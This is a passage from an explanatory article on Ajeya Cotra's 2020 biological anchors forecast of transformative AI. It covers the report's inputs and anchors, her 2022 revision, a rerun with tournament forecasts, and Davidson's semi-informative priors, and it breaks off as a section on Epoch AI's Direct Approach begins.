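# How later AI timeline models reuse the 2020 biological anchors projections

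## The 2020 biological anchors report and its four inputs

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some high level of capability, such as doing most of the work that people do now. Some forecasters survey experts, and others extrapolate from test scores or long-run economic growth. Still others estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system, and then roughly when a developer will be able to pay for it. Developers train AI systems by running very large numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable systems, and the chips keep getting cheaper.

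Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast of this kind as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated the computation needed to train "transformative AI" by comparing the training with things biology has already done, such as running a human brain for a few decades. She then projected when that much computation would become affordable. Her median was about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. She recalled these figures in her 2022 post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, where she moved her dates earlier.

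The biological anchors report never got past the draft stage. Cotra posted it in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that she had mostly worked on the structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux". The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, later published a guide to the argument called *Grokking Bioanchors*. According to the guide, the report runs to over 200 pages with its appendices and had already informed work in AI governance, though few people had probably read all of it. Later forecasters reused both the structure and the numbers. Two of the resulting models are Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's economic model GATE (2025). It is hard to tell what they kept without knowing the original in some detail.

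### What Cotra set out to date

Cotra defined a transformative model as one that would raise the growth rate of the world economy about tenfold, from around 3% a year to around 30%. If somebody had trained one in 2020, the economy would have doubled by about 2024. She thought the model could do this by automating a wide range of jobs, or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering and so bringing forward other technologies. In his layperson's summary, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, used a looser definition, AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". The later models have their own targets, so two forecasts with different dates may not disagree.

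Strictly speaking, the model estimates when training transformative AI becomes affordable, meaning the first year in which someone would pay for a large enough training run. It uses four inputs.

- The training requirement: the computation it would take to train the model with the algorithms of 2020, given as a probability distribution.
- Hardware price-performance: how much computation one dollar buys.
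- The spending path: how many dollars go into the largest training run in each year.
- Algorithmic progress: how fast the requirement falls as researchers find better methods.

Price-performance multiplied by spending gives the amount of computation available in a given year, while algorithmic progress reduces the amount required. The forecast for that year is the probability that the available amount meets the requirement. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. AlphaStar, the StarCraft-playing system that Cotra counted as the most computation-intensive training run of 2019, took about 10^23 FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

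### From a brain to a training requirement

Cotra starts with the speed of the human brain, drawing on her colleague Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith put the number of synapses at 10^14 to 10^15, each passing a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Cotra took 10^15 as her central estimate and added one order of magnitude because she thought the neural network designs of 2020 were probably less efficient than the brain's. This gives a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second (the running time that corresponds to one second of human experience).

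Cotra next estimated the size of the model. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) each time they process an input, and she guessed that processing 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would be enough. She settled on about 30 FLOP per second per parameter, which gave roughly 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

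Bigger models need more training examples, and some examples take longer to deliver than others. Cotra wrote the total as

```
training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α
```

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, P the number of parameters, and K × P^α the number of training examples, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8 in her worked cases. H is the effective horizon length. It measures how much subjective time has to pass before anyone can tell which of two similar versions of the model does better. A network that predicts the next word gets that feedback almost at once. One that has to learn how to master an unfamiliar profession might need months per example. With H at one subjective year, the central values multiply out to about 2×10^38 FLOP, close to the median of 10^38 that Cotra reports for that case. (For shorter horizons the same multiplication lands 7 to 20 times above her medians. She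 combined whole distributions and did not just multiply central values.)

Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and she thought everything from one second to several years was plausible. The case for long horizons starts from how inefficiently current training methods use data. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, whereas a human professional trains for a few years. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 read about 3,000 human years' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job. Cotra concluded that a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution apparently selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so a developer might need training examples of similar length.

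The argument for short horizons is that a model could learn to do long tasks without training directly on them. Human feedback can reward behaviour whose payoff comes much later. A model might learn brief reasoning steps and chain them together, and skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. Cotra initially leaned towards long horizons but became unsure, so she split the range into three hypotheses, with median horizons of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year.

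### Six anchors and their weights

Those three neural network hypotheses account for half of the six anchors. The other three use biology more directly.

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 FLOP per second by the billion seconds (about 32 years) that a person takes to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised the median by three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words. She did so partly because of an earlier comparison by Paul Christiano, who found that human artefacts tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts.

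The genome anchor uses the same brain-sized F but sets the number of parameters near 7.5×10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome, with horizons of one to 32 years. Cotra was sceptical of it because mice have genomes of about the same size as ours. The hypothesis also implied that a few million dollars should already have been enough to build a system that learns new video games as fast as a person does, but nobody had built one.

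The evolution anchor adds up all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any moment over 10^16 seconds, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's that performed 10^4 FLOP per second. The total is 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation to age 32, scaled up | 10^28 | 5% |
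| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples lasting seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples lasting hours to days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples lasting months to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
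| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Before combining the anchors, Cotra reduced the probability they gave to low amounts of compute. She reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, since AlphaStar cost only about $1 million. She set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to zero and made progressively smaller reductions above that, ending at 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the rest hardly changed.

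The combined distribution is a weighted mixture. Each draw selects an anchor with the probability in the last column, then a requirement from that anchor's own distribution. The three anchors with the lowest compute requirements hold 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor raises the total to 65%, so the median falls somewhere around the medium-horizon values. The last 10% covers the case where even evolution's compute would be too little, which Cotra assumed would mean no transformative AI this century.

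Cotra set these weights by judgement. She first gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of compute or less would suffice, then an 80% chance for the long-horizon anchor's amount or less, and then divided up the remaining probability. She could see how someone else would put the 80% figure at one third. That change would move nearly half of the total probability to 10^38 FLOP and beyond and produce a very different median, even with the biological estimates unchanged.

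### The three projections

The remaining inputs are trends, each with a starting value, a growth rate and a ceiling.

| Projection | Starting value | Growth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, 4×10^17 in 2025 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 10^24 FLOP per dollar |
| Spending path | $1 billion for the largest run in 2025 | Doubles every 2 years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows 3% a year |
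| Algorithmic progress | The 2020 requirement of each anchor | Requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years | A 100-fold to 100,000-fold fall by 2100, depending on the anchor |

The estimate of hardware price-performance is based on a dataset of past chip prices. Cotra called 10^17 FLOP per dollar optimistic even for a well-run training job in 2020, though it matches her AlphaStar figures (10^23 FLOP for about $1 million). The growth rate has drawn more criticism. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) argues that price-performance will not keep doubling every two and a half years for half a century.

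Cotra projected spending by extending the recent trend in training costs to $1 billion in 2025, then assuming slower growth after that. In his review *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander noted that the $1 billion figure looked strange at the time, when OpenAI had started out with that much in total. Cotra based the spending ceiling of 1% of GDP on past megaprojects and a judgement about what a rich country might tolerate, rather than on any trend in AI spending. By Alexander's figures, the United States spent about 0.5% of its GDP on the Manhattan Project at its height, so the ceiling allows for an effort twice as large relative to the economy.

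Cotra said that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three inputs. Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown took six models that had led the field on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, between 2012 and 2019. They retrained each one until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 model, and recorded the computation used. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which implies a halving about every 16 months. Cotra also cited a halving time of about 13 months for software that solves standard optimisation problems. An older study by Katja Grace covered six other domains. Cotra did not examine it closely, but Christiano, who knew the study, put its halving times at 13 to 36 months.

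She then chose slower rates than nearly all of this evidence suggested: a halving every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. She reasoned that image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear score, which many researchers can work on directly. Nobody has trained a transformative model yet, so researchers can't measure progress on training one that way, and gains would have to carry over from other tasks.

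Cotra's reason for assuming slower progress is sensible, but it doesn't establish how much slower. Over 20 years, a 16-month halving time cuts the compute requirement about 33,000-fold and a two-year halving time cuts it about 1,000-fold, a difference of one and a half orders of magnitude. Later evidence has mostly pointed to faster progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a halving time of about 8 months for 2012 to 2023, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Even Cotra's fastest rate is slower than that range. However, they also measured progress on two narrow text benchmarks, so her worry applies to their estimate as well.

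### Effective compute and the arrival date

Cotra treated better algorithms as reducing the compute required, whereas most later forecasters treat them as increasing the compute available. These forecasters use a quantity called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms relative to some base year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecasting tool, defines it as the physical FLOP that would be needed to reach a given performance if algorithms had not improved. If algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2020, a training run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 10^28 effective FLOP.

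The two conventions give the same date for a single requirement but differ across Cotra's six anchors, because she let algorithms improve at different speeds for different anchors. A model with one figure for effective compute cannot represent those different speeds.

With everything in effective compute, the arrival date is one line of arithmetic:

```
years to arrival = (log10 of requirement − log10 of largest 2020 run)
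                   / yearly growth in orders of magnitude
```

If the requirement is 10^36 FLOP and the largest run in 2020 used 10^23.5 FLOP (about the size of GPT-3's), the gap is 12.5 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, it gains log10(3.6) = 0.556 orders of magnitude a year and closes the gap in about 22 years, or by 2042.

These are round numbers for illustration, and growth in Cotra's own projections is not constant. Her projections imply that effective compute grows about sixfold a year up to 2025, while spending rises from millions of dollars to a billion, and about 2.6-fold a year afterwards. Growth slows again in the early 2040s, when two limits take effect. Spending, which starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, reaches 1% of US GDP and can then grow only as fast as the economy. At about the same time, algorithmic progress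 reaches the limit she set for the medium-horizon anchor, an improvement of three orders of magnitude.

The table below projects her 2025 values forward to each anchor's median requirement, first with constant growth and then with growth that stops at each ceiling. This is rough arithmetic on her inputs, whereas her spreadsheet uses full distributions.

| Anchor | Year affordable at constant growth | Year affordable with the ceilings |
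|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2035 |
| Genome | 2042 | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 2042 | 2043 |
| Long horizon | 2050 | 2062 |
| Evolution | 2057 | 2077 |

So the simple formula works well for the anchors that require less computation, but is off by one or two decades for those that require the most. Cotra's full calculation gave about an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability rises more slowly after 2050 largely because of the ceilings and the 10% of probability that she had excluded from this century at the outset.

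In both Cotra's projections and the formula, growth depends only on the date. If less capable AI systems begin to speed up chip design or AI research, growth should accelerate before transformative AI arrives, but the 2020 model doesn't allow for this.

### How much the projections decide

The six medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and each anchor also has a wide spread of its own. A critic can object that such a range rules out very little, and that the projected date comes from the growth rates Cotra applied to it.

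The formula partly supports this. In the example above, changing the requirement by an order of magnitude shifts the date by 1.8 years, while raising yearly growth from 3.6 times to 4.1 times shifts it by 2 years. A tenfold error in the training requirement therefore matters no more than a modest error in the trend, which includes algorithmic progress, the input that Cotra studied least. A tenfold error in the speed of the brain shifts the date by three to four years, because Cotra assumes that a model that runs ten times as much computation per second also has ten times the parameters and needs more training data, which raises the requirement by about two orders of magnitude. The 2022 comment on her draft adds that she gave the projections as single values. All of the uncertainty in her final distribution therefore comes from the requirement, and none from projections such as prices in 2060.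 Allowing for uncertainty in the projections, and for slower hardware, makes the distribution wider and later. More recent criticism implies earlier dates. The 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a finding that Cotra had set the growth of effective compute too low.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, criticized the anchors themselves. He argued that the amount of computation a brain or natural selection uses is of very little help in estimating how much a differently designed machine would need.

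Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the specific criticisms of the method but defended it for the more modest purpose of setting limits on the reasonable range of dates. Cotra's text supports that reading for the upper limit. She called the long-horizon anchor a "naive default view" that errs on the conservative side, and argued that the evolution anchor leaves room for a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, trained on far more data than current trends suggest. She thought few experts could say with confidence that a training run of that size would fail. If even such a run becomes affordable by the late 2070s, transformative AI within the century looks more likely than not, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require a precise view of the brain.

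This defence seems right as an answer about the century. But the upper bound depends on the projections even more than the median does, since hardware has to keep improving for fifty years rather than twenty. The lower bound rests on the argument that companies would already have trained a cheap transformative model if one were possible, which is weak evidence about training runs that nobody has tried. The defence also doesn't support the median of 2050, which is the figure people repeat. That median depends on both the weights and the growth rates, and a reader with different views on either can move it by decades.

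### Five kinds of reuse

Since the parts of the calculation come apart so easily, "based on Cotra" can mean several things. The cases that follow involve five.

- Structure: a later modeller keeps the form of the calculation and fills it with new contents. Epoch AI did this in the Direct Approach tool, which has the same four components but takes its training requirement from a separate argument.
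- Numerical value: a number passes into the new model unchanged. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* adopts Cotra's 1% of GDP, about $233 billion for the United States in 2021, as the threshold for its forecast of training costs. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* checks new projections of training computation against her six medians.
- Estimation method: the modeller repeats her procedure and may get a different answer, as would someone who put the brain at 10^14 FLOP per second and worked through the same formula for the training requirement.
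- Underlying data: two people fit different curves to the same measurements, for instance the six ImageNet models.
- Final output: the modeller takes the finished distribution of dates, perhaps to average it with other forecasts or to use it as a starting point for an update.

Reusing the data carries over different errors from reusing the structure. If image recognition is a poor guide to progress in general, all forecasts that rely on the Hernandez and Brown measurements are wrong in the same direction, however original their statistics. A model that borrows only the structure avoids this error, but if that structure has no feedback from AI to research, replacing every number won't add it.

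## The original model rerun with new inputs, 2022 to 2023

The simplest way to reuse the biological anchors calculation is to keep the formula and change the numbers. Cotra did some of this in August 2022, when she moved her median from 2050 to 2040, although the new date was not really an output of the model. Another group later put forecasts from a tournament into her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2090.

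### Cotra's 2022 revision

Cotra's new probabilities for transformative AI were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. These figures are her overall views, which had roughly matched the model's results in 2020. In 2022, however, she combined corrections to the model's inputs with changes of judgement that she never quantified. The first three rows below are corrections to the calculation, and the rest are mostly changes of judgement.

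| Part of the forecast | 2020 | 2022 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance in 2020 | 10^17 FLOP per dollar | Nearly 10^18 | Newer chips, bulk discounts, better use of each chip |
| Shortest horizon with its own anchor | About 32 seconds | About 1 second | A scaled-up language model might be enough |
| Training examples for N parameters | Grow as N^0.8 | Grow as N | New results on training language models |
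| $1 billion training run by 2025 | Expected | "A little less likely" | Market downturn |
| What the model has to do | Almost all remote work, especially research | Most machine learning research and engineering | Automated AI research would soon deliver the rest |
| Trends in hardware, algorithms and spending | Depend only on the date | Should respond to investment and to AI itself | Useful AI attracts money and can do research |

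The hardware correction is the simplest. Cotra had used the V100, a chip from 2018, and its 2020 successor did 2 to 3 times as much computation per dollar. Large companies also paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and developers were getting about half of a chip's theoretical speed rather than a third. Together, these changes raise her estimate of computation per dollar by a factor of about 9 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). She kept the doubling time of 2.5 years, so the whole projection rises by that factor. Her 2020 projections imply that effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year after 2025, and at that rate the correction brings the date forward by a little over two years.

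The change to training data about cancels the hardware correction. In 2022 DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla language model showed that developers get the most from a fixed amount of computation if they increase the data in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra bases the size of her model on the brain, so this result makes her training run more expensive. At 20 to 30 examples per parameter, the ratio people usually take from the Chinchilla result, a model with 3×10^14 parameters needs roughly ten times as many examples as her 2020 formula gave.

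Some of Cotra's readers thought Chinchilla should have made her dates earlier. One argued that an animal can't easily get more data, since it would have to live longer or take in information faster. Evolution may therefore have made brains larger than they would need to be with plentiful data, and a much smaller artificial network could match them. Someone who extrapolates from the performance of existing models would also take a better training recipe as a reason for earlier dates. Cotra's update made her dates later only because she still assumed a brain-sized model.

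If the numerical corrections nearly cancel, most of the ten-year shift must come from elsewhere, probably from Cotra's lower threshold for what counts as transformative. She had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. She now thought that automating most of AI development would be enough, because the automated developers could then build an AI that does scientific research. For example, if human researchers would need ten more years to train such an AI, AI systems that made them ten times faster would reduce that to one year.

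A narrower job probably needs a smaller model, and shorter training examples may be enough. Cotra still saw little evidence that developers could cheaply train a model to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, but an AI programmer might not need that ability. Code is plentiful, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper shows less of the reasoning behind an experiment. She also gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain and trained with a horizon of about one second.

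With her 2020 inputs, the median requirement of the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable in about 2043 and that of the short-horizon anchor in about 2035. Roughly estimated, moving the centre of the distribution from the first to the second would account for most of the ten years, even if prices and spending stayed the same. But the definition has changed too, so the 2040 median is partly a forecast of a different event. One reader doubted that automating AI development would speed it up so much, since large experiments are limited by computation as well as labour.

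Cotra's remaining updates came from watching the field. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted. However, companies had found fewer commercial uses for language models than she had expected. She acknowledged that she might revise too little, because a large change could make her earlier view look unreasonable, or too much, because most of her friends expected AI soon.

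The old spending projection still shaped Cotra's view. Readers pointed out that her new probabilities rise by nearly 4 percentage points a year in the late 2030s but by only 1 point a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that developers couldn't keep increasing their spending so quickly once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. She expected this slowdown in the 2040s or 2050s. One reader answered that her numbers make sense only if it comes right around 2040.

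### Tournament forecasts as inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk. They discussed their forecasts in teams. Three of the questions came close to Cotra's inputs:

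- Hardware: the lowest price of one gigaFLOPS (a billion FLOP per second) on a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.
- Spending: the amount spent on computation in the largest AI experiment by the same dates.
- Algorithms: the improvement in training efficiency on ImageNet since AlexNet, by the end of 2024 and 2030.

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post written with the institute, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet and left the training requirement as it was. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. The spreadsheet needs starting values and growth rates, so Hadshar used the 2024 forecasts of hardware and spending as starting values and then found the steady growth that would connect them to the 2050 forecasts:

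```
doubling time = (2050 − 2024) / log2(2050 forecast / 2024 forecast)
```

The calculation for algorithms is similar but runs from 2024 to 2030. Hadshar then used all three rates for the whole period from 2025 to 2100.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4×10^17 for 2025, revised in 2022 to 3.8×10^18 | 7×10^17 for 2024 |
| Doubling time of price-performance | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
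| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

(Cotra's written argument gives a doubling time of about two years for spending between 2025 and 2040. Hadshar used the 2.5 years in the spreadsheet, and Cotra agreed that this was reasonable.)

With the superforecasters' medians, the probability that the computation is affordable by 2050 is about 20%, compared with 46% on Cotra's 2020 inputs. By 2100 it is about 60%, compared with 78%. Hadshar translates these probabilities into a median of about 2090.

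Hadshar also ran the model with the superforecasters' more extreme answers. The most aggressive run combined their 5th percentile for prices with their 95th percentiles for spending and algorithms, and gave a median of about 2065. The most conservative run used the opposite percentiles and gave a 31% chance by 2100. Hadshar treats the two results as a 90% interval. If the errors in the three inputs were independent, all three would rarely be this extreme at once, so the interval should be wider than a true 90% interval. The experts' median forecasts gave similar results to the superforecasters', but the experts' most aggressive inputs gave a 51% chance by 2050, the only result higher than Cotra's for that year.

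### Why spending matters most

Spending growth accounts for more of the difference than any other input Hadshar replaced. The figures in the table imply that the superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2050 to cost about $300 million. In Cotra's projection, spending has reached her ceiling of 1% of US GDP by then, or roughly $500 billion, which is more than three orders of magnitude higher. The difference in hardware by 2050 is a little under one order of magnitude using Cotra's 2020 values, or nearly two using her revised ones.

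Cotra based her spending estimate on what a company could pay if it thought it was about to train a transformative model. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and market values near $1 trillion, and she thought they might borrow 10% to 50% of their market value. She concluded that by 2040 a project could spend about $100 billion on the computation for its final training run. Many of the superforecasters instead started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Some argued that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for several years, that language models were short of training data, or that technology companies were cutting back.

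Faster algorithmic progress did little to offset this. Hadshar also tried slowing the superforecasters' rate, much as Cotra had slowed the measured ones, by lengthening the halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years. The results barely changed. This may be partly because Cotra capped total algorithmic improvement. For the medium-horizon anchor the cap is a thousandfold, which algorithms reach before 2050 at either rate. After that, the date depends on hardware and spending.

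### Mismatched questions and early misses

Hadshar says none of the tournament questions matched Cotra's inputs exactly. The forecasts of algorithmic progress covered six years of a 75-year projection and concerned image recognition on ImageNet, which may have little to do with progress towards transformative AI. They also gave a single rate, while Cotra had a separate rate for each anchor. On hardware, the superforecasters had to predict retail prices, whereas Cotra allowed for bulk discounts and for chips becoming better suited to machine learning. Some of the gap between their hardware forecasts therefore comes from this difference in what they were estimating rather than from disagreement.

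Some of the 2024 forecasts were already failing when Hadshar compared them with Epoch AI's estimates as of 2023. Price-performance had passed both the superforecasters' figure for 2024 and Cotra's revised figure for 2025, and it was outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. The most expensive training run to date had cost more than the $35 million the superforecasters expected by the end of 2024. Since that record cannot fall, their forecast was certain to be too low. Cotra's $1 billion was more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate, so the superforecasters were proportionally closer at that point.

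The hardware forecast missed because many forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. Some predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than those already available, and one team noted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. The faulty data seems a good reason to discount the starting value. It also affects the growth rate, because Hadshar calculated the doubling time from the same 2024 forecast.

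Epoch AI had also estimated from past data that better algorithms halved the computation needed about every nine months, roughly twice as fast as the superforecasters expected. The early evidence on all three inputs therefore suggested that 2090 was too late. It couldn't show by how much, because a forecast for 2024 tests only the start of a growth rate that has to hold until 2100.

### What new inputs can test

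Rerunning the model with new inputs can show which inputs, and which disagreements about them, matter to the forecast. Here a disagreement about spending and chip prices moves the median by about forty years. People can measure both as they change, so anyone who accepts Cotra's requirement distribution has good reason to watch the cost of the largest training runs closely.

But the forty years depend on that distribution. On the superforecasters' median inputs, the lifetime anchor's requirement of 10^28 FLOP becomes affordable in the early 2030s, only a few years later than on Cotra's. The medium-horizon anchor's 3×10^34 FLOP becomes affordable around 2080 instead of 2043. These dates are again rough arithmetic with her ceilings. If the true requirement is near the bottom of her range, the tournament forecasts are compatible with transformative AI quite soon. Hadshar makes the same point,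 and the tournament had no question that could help determine whether the requirement is low or high.

Changing the inputs also leaves the model's structure unchanged. The superforecasters could make spending grow more slowly, but the spreadsheet had no input for whether AI would speed up research, or whether affordable computation would produce transformative AI at all. Their own forecasts suggest that these omissions matter a lot. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. That is a lower threshold than Cotra's growth rate of around 30% a year, so the definition can't explain why the superforecasters' probability is so much lower.

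The superforecasters' answers also weren't fully consistent, because they gave growth of that size a lower chance by 2100 (3%) than by 2070. Even so, a ninefold gap is hard to explain by careless answers. Most of their scepticism seems to concern the parts of the model that Hadshar held fixed, so 2090 is best read as Cotra's forecast with slower spending and hardware growth rather than as the superforecasters' own date.

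## Reuse in forecasts built on other arguments, 2021 to 2023

Putting new numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet keeps her main argument, the comparison with the brain. Two other forecasts from these years use different arguments. One treats AI research as a long series of failed attempts, and the other extrapolates from how well language models predict text. These arguments could have led to very different dates, but both forecasts also needed a projection of future training runs and reused Cotra's.

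### Estimating from past failures

Six months after Cotra posted her draft, her Open Philanthropy colleague Tom Davidson asked, in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), when someone should expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) contrasts Cotra's reasoning about how AI development works with Davidson's method, which assumes almost nothing about it.

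He started from a rule that Laplace devised for estimating the chance of an event from its record so far. Each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster picks a probability for the very first trial, 1/N, and every failure then lowers the estimate for the next one. In the version Davidson mostly used, after n failures,

```
chance of success in the next trial    = 1 / (N + n)
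chance of success in the next m trials = m / (N + n + m − 1)
```

Laplace's own rule sets N to 2. After the 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, it gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that the field's founders had a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson thought this absurd and preferred N = 300, which gives a 1 in 364 chance in the next year and a 16 in 379 chance, or about 4%, by 2036.

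The 64 failures only lower the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364, so the forecast is pessimistic almost entirely because of the starting value of 1/300. Davidson based that value on how often comparable efforts succeed, such as technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and notable mathematical conjectures (an open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year). He called all of these arguments fairly weak and thought any starting value from 1/1000 to 1/100 was reasonable, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance by 2036. A commenter on the *Grokking* guide called the framework useless, arguing that AI research has no clear "first trial" that could be given a sensible probability.

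Davidson's second version counts a trial every time the total research effort ever spent on AI grows by 1%, rather than every year. He estimated that this total was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. AI therefore has more trials each year than a typical field, and the estimate for 2036 rises to 8%. This version needs a forecast of the number of researchers but not of computation.

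### Counting trials by computation

In Davidson's third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run so far. About 231 such increases make up one order of magnitude, so orders of magnitude are easier to count. He needed to know how many had passed since 1956 and how many more would pass by 2036.

Davidson based much of his estimate of growth in training computation on Cotra's work. In her data, the price of computation fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, and she projected another hundredfold fall by 2036. Davidson considered two cases for spending on the largest training run of 2036. The aggressive case was $100 billion, the high end of Cotra's forecast. The conservative case was $100 million, his own figure, and he noted that the largest runs were already within one and a half orders of magnitude of it. Compared with GPT-3, which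 used about 3×10^23 FLOP and cost about $4.6 million, the largest run of 2036 would use 3.3 orders of magnitude more computation in the conservative case and 6.3 in the aggressive one.

The rule also needs a chance per trial. Davidson used four ways of setting it, and biology enters three of them.

- Lifetime: AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a run reaches 10^24 FLOP, a brain's total to age 30.
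- Evolution: AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's total for animal evolution. Counting starts only at 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks, because developers would have to run a brain-sized system for at least that long to get the bugs out.
- Even spread: 80% of the probability is spread evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP.
- No biology: the chance follows from the researcher-year version, once one knows how many doublings of computation are worth one doubling of research. Davidson used about five. He got this from the ImageNet measurements that Cotra had also used, in which efficiency doubled 5.5 times while, on his estimate, research effort doubled about once.

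In the evolution case, N is 20 orders of magnitude. GPT-3 had already covered 2.5 orders of magnitude without producing AGI, and the conservative case adds 3.3 more. The formula gives 3.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%.

| How the chance per trial is set | AGI by 2036, $100 million run | AGI by 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| No biology | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime | 9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 13% | 22% |
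| Even spread | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

Davidson weighted the two spending cases equally and got about 15%, nearly four times the calendar-year figure. Without the biological estimates it would have been about 10%. He attributed most of the difference to the late start at 10^21 FLOP, which leaves few past failures to lower the probability. He admitted that these estimates departed from the spirit of a report meant to ignore the details of AI, but kept them because the results were broadly similar to his other method's.

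For his overall forecast, Davidson gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He assumed here that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2036, eleven years later than in Cotra's projection, and then stay there. By Epoch AI's reading of his curve, the probability reaches 10% around 2044 and doesn't reach 50% this century. Davidson also calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, the estimate for 2036 would drop to 4.6%.

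### A bound from scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates the training requirement from language models themselves. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, complained that Cotra's model had many free variables and a training requirement spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra's model also forecast only the final system, so nobody could test it against earlier, weaker ones.

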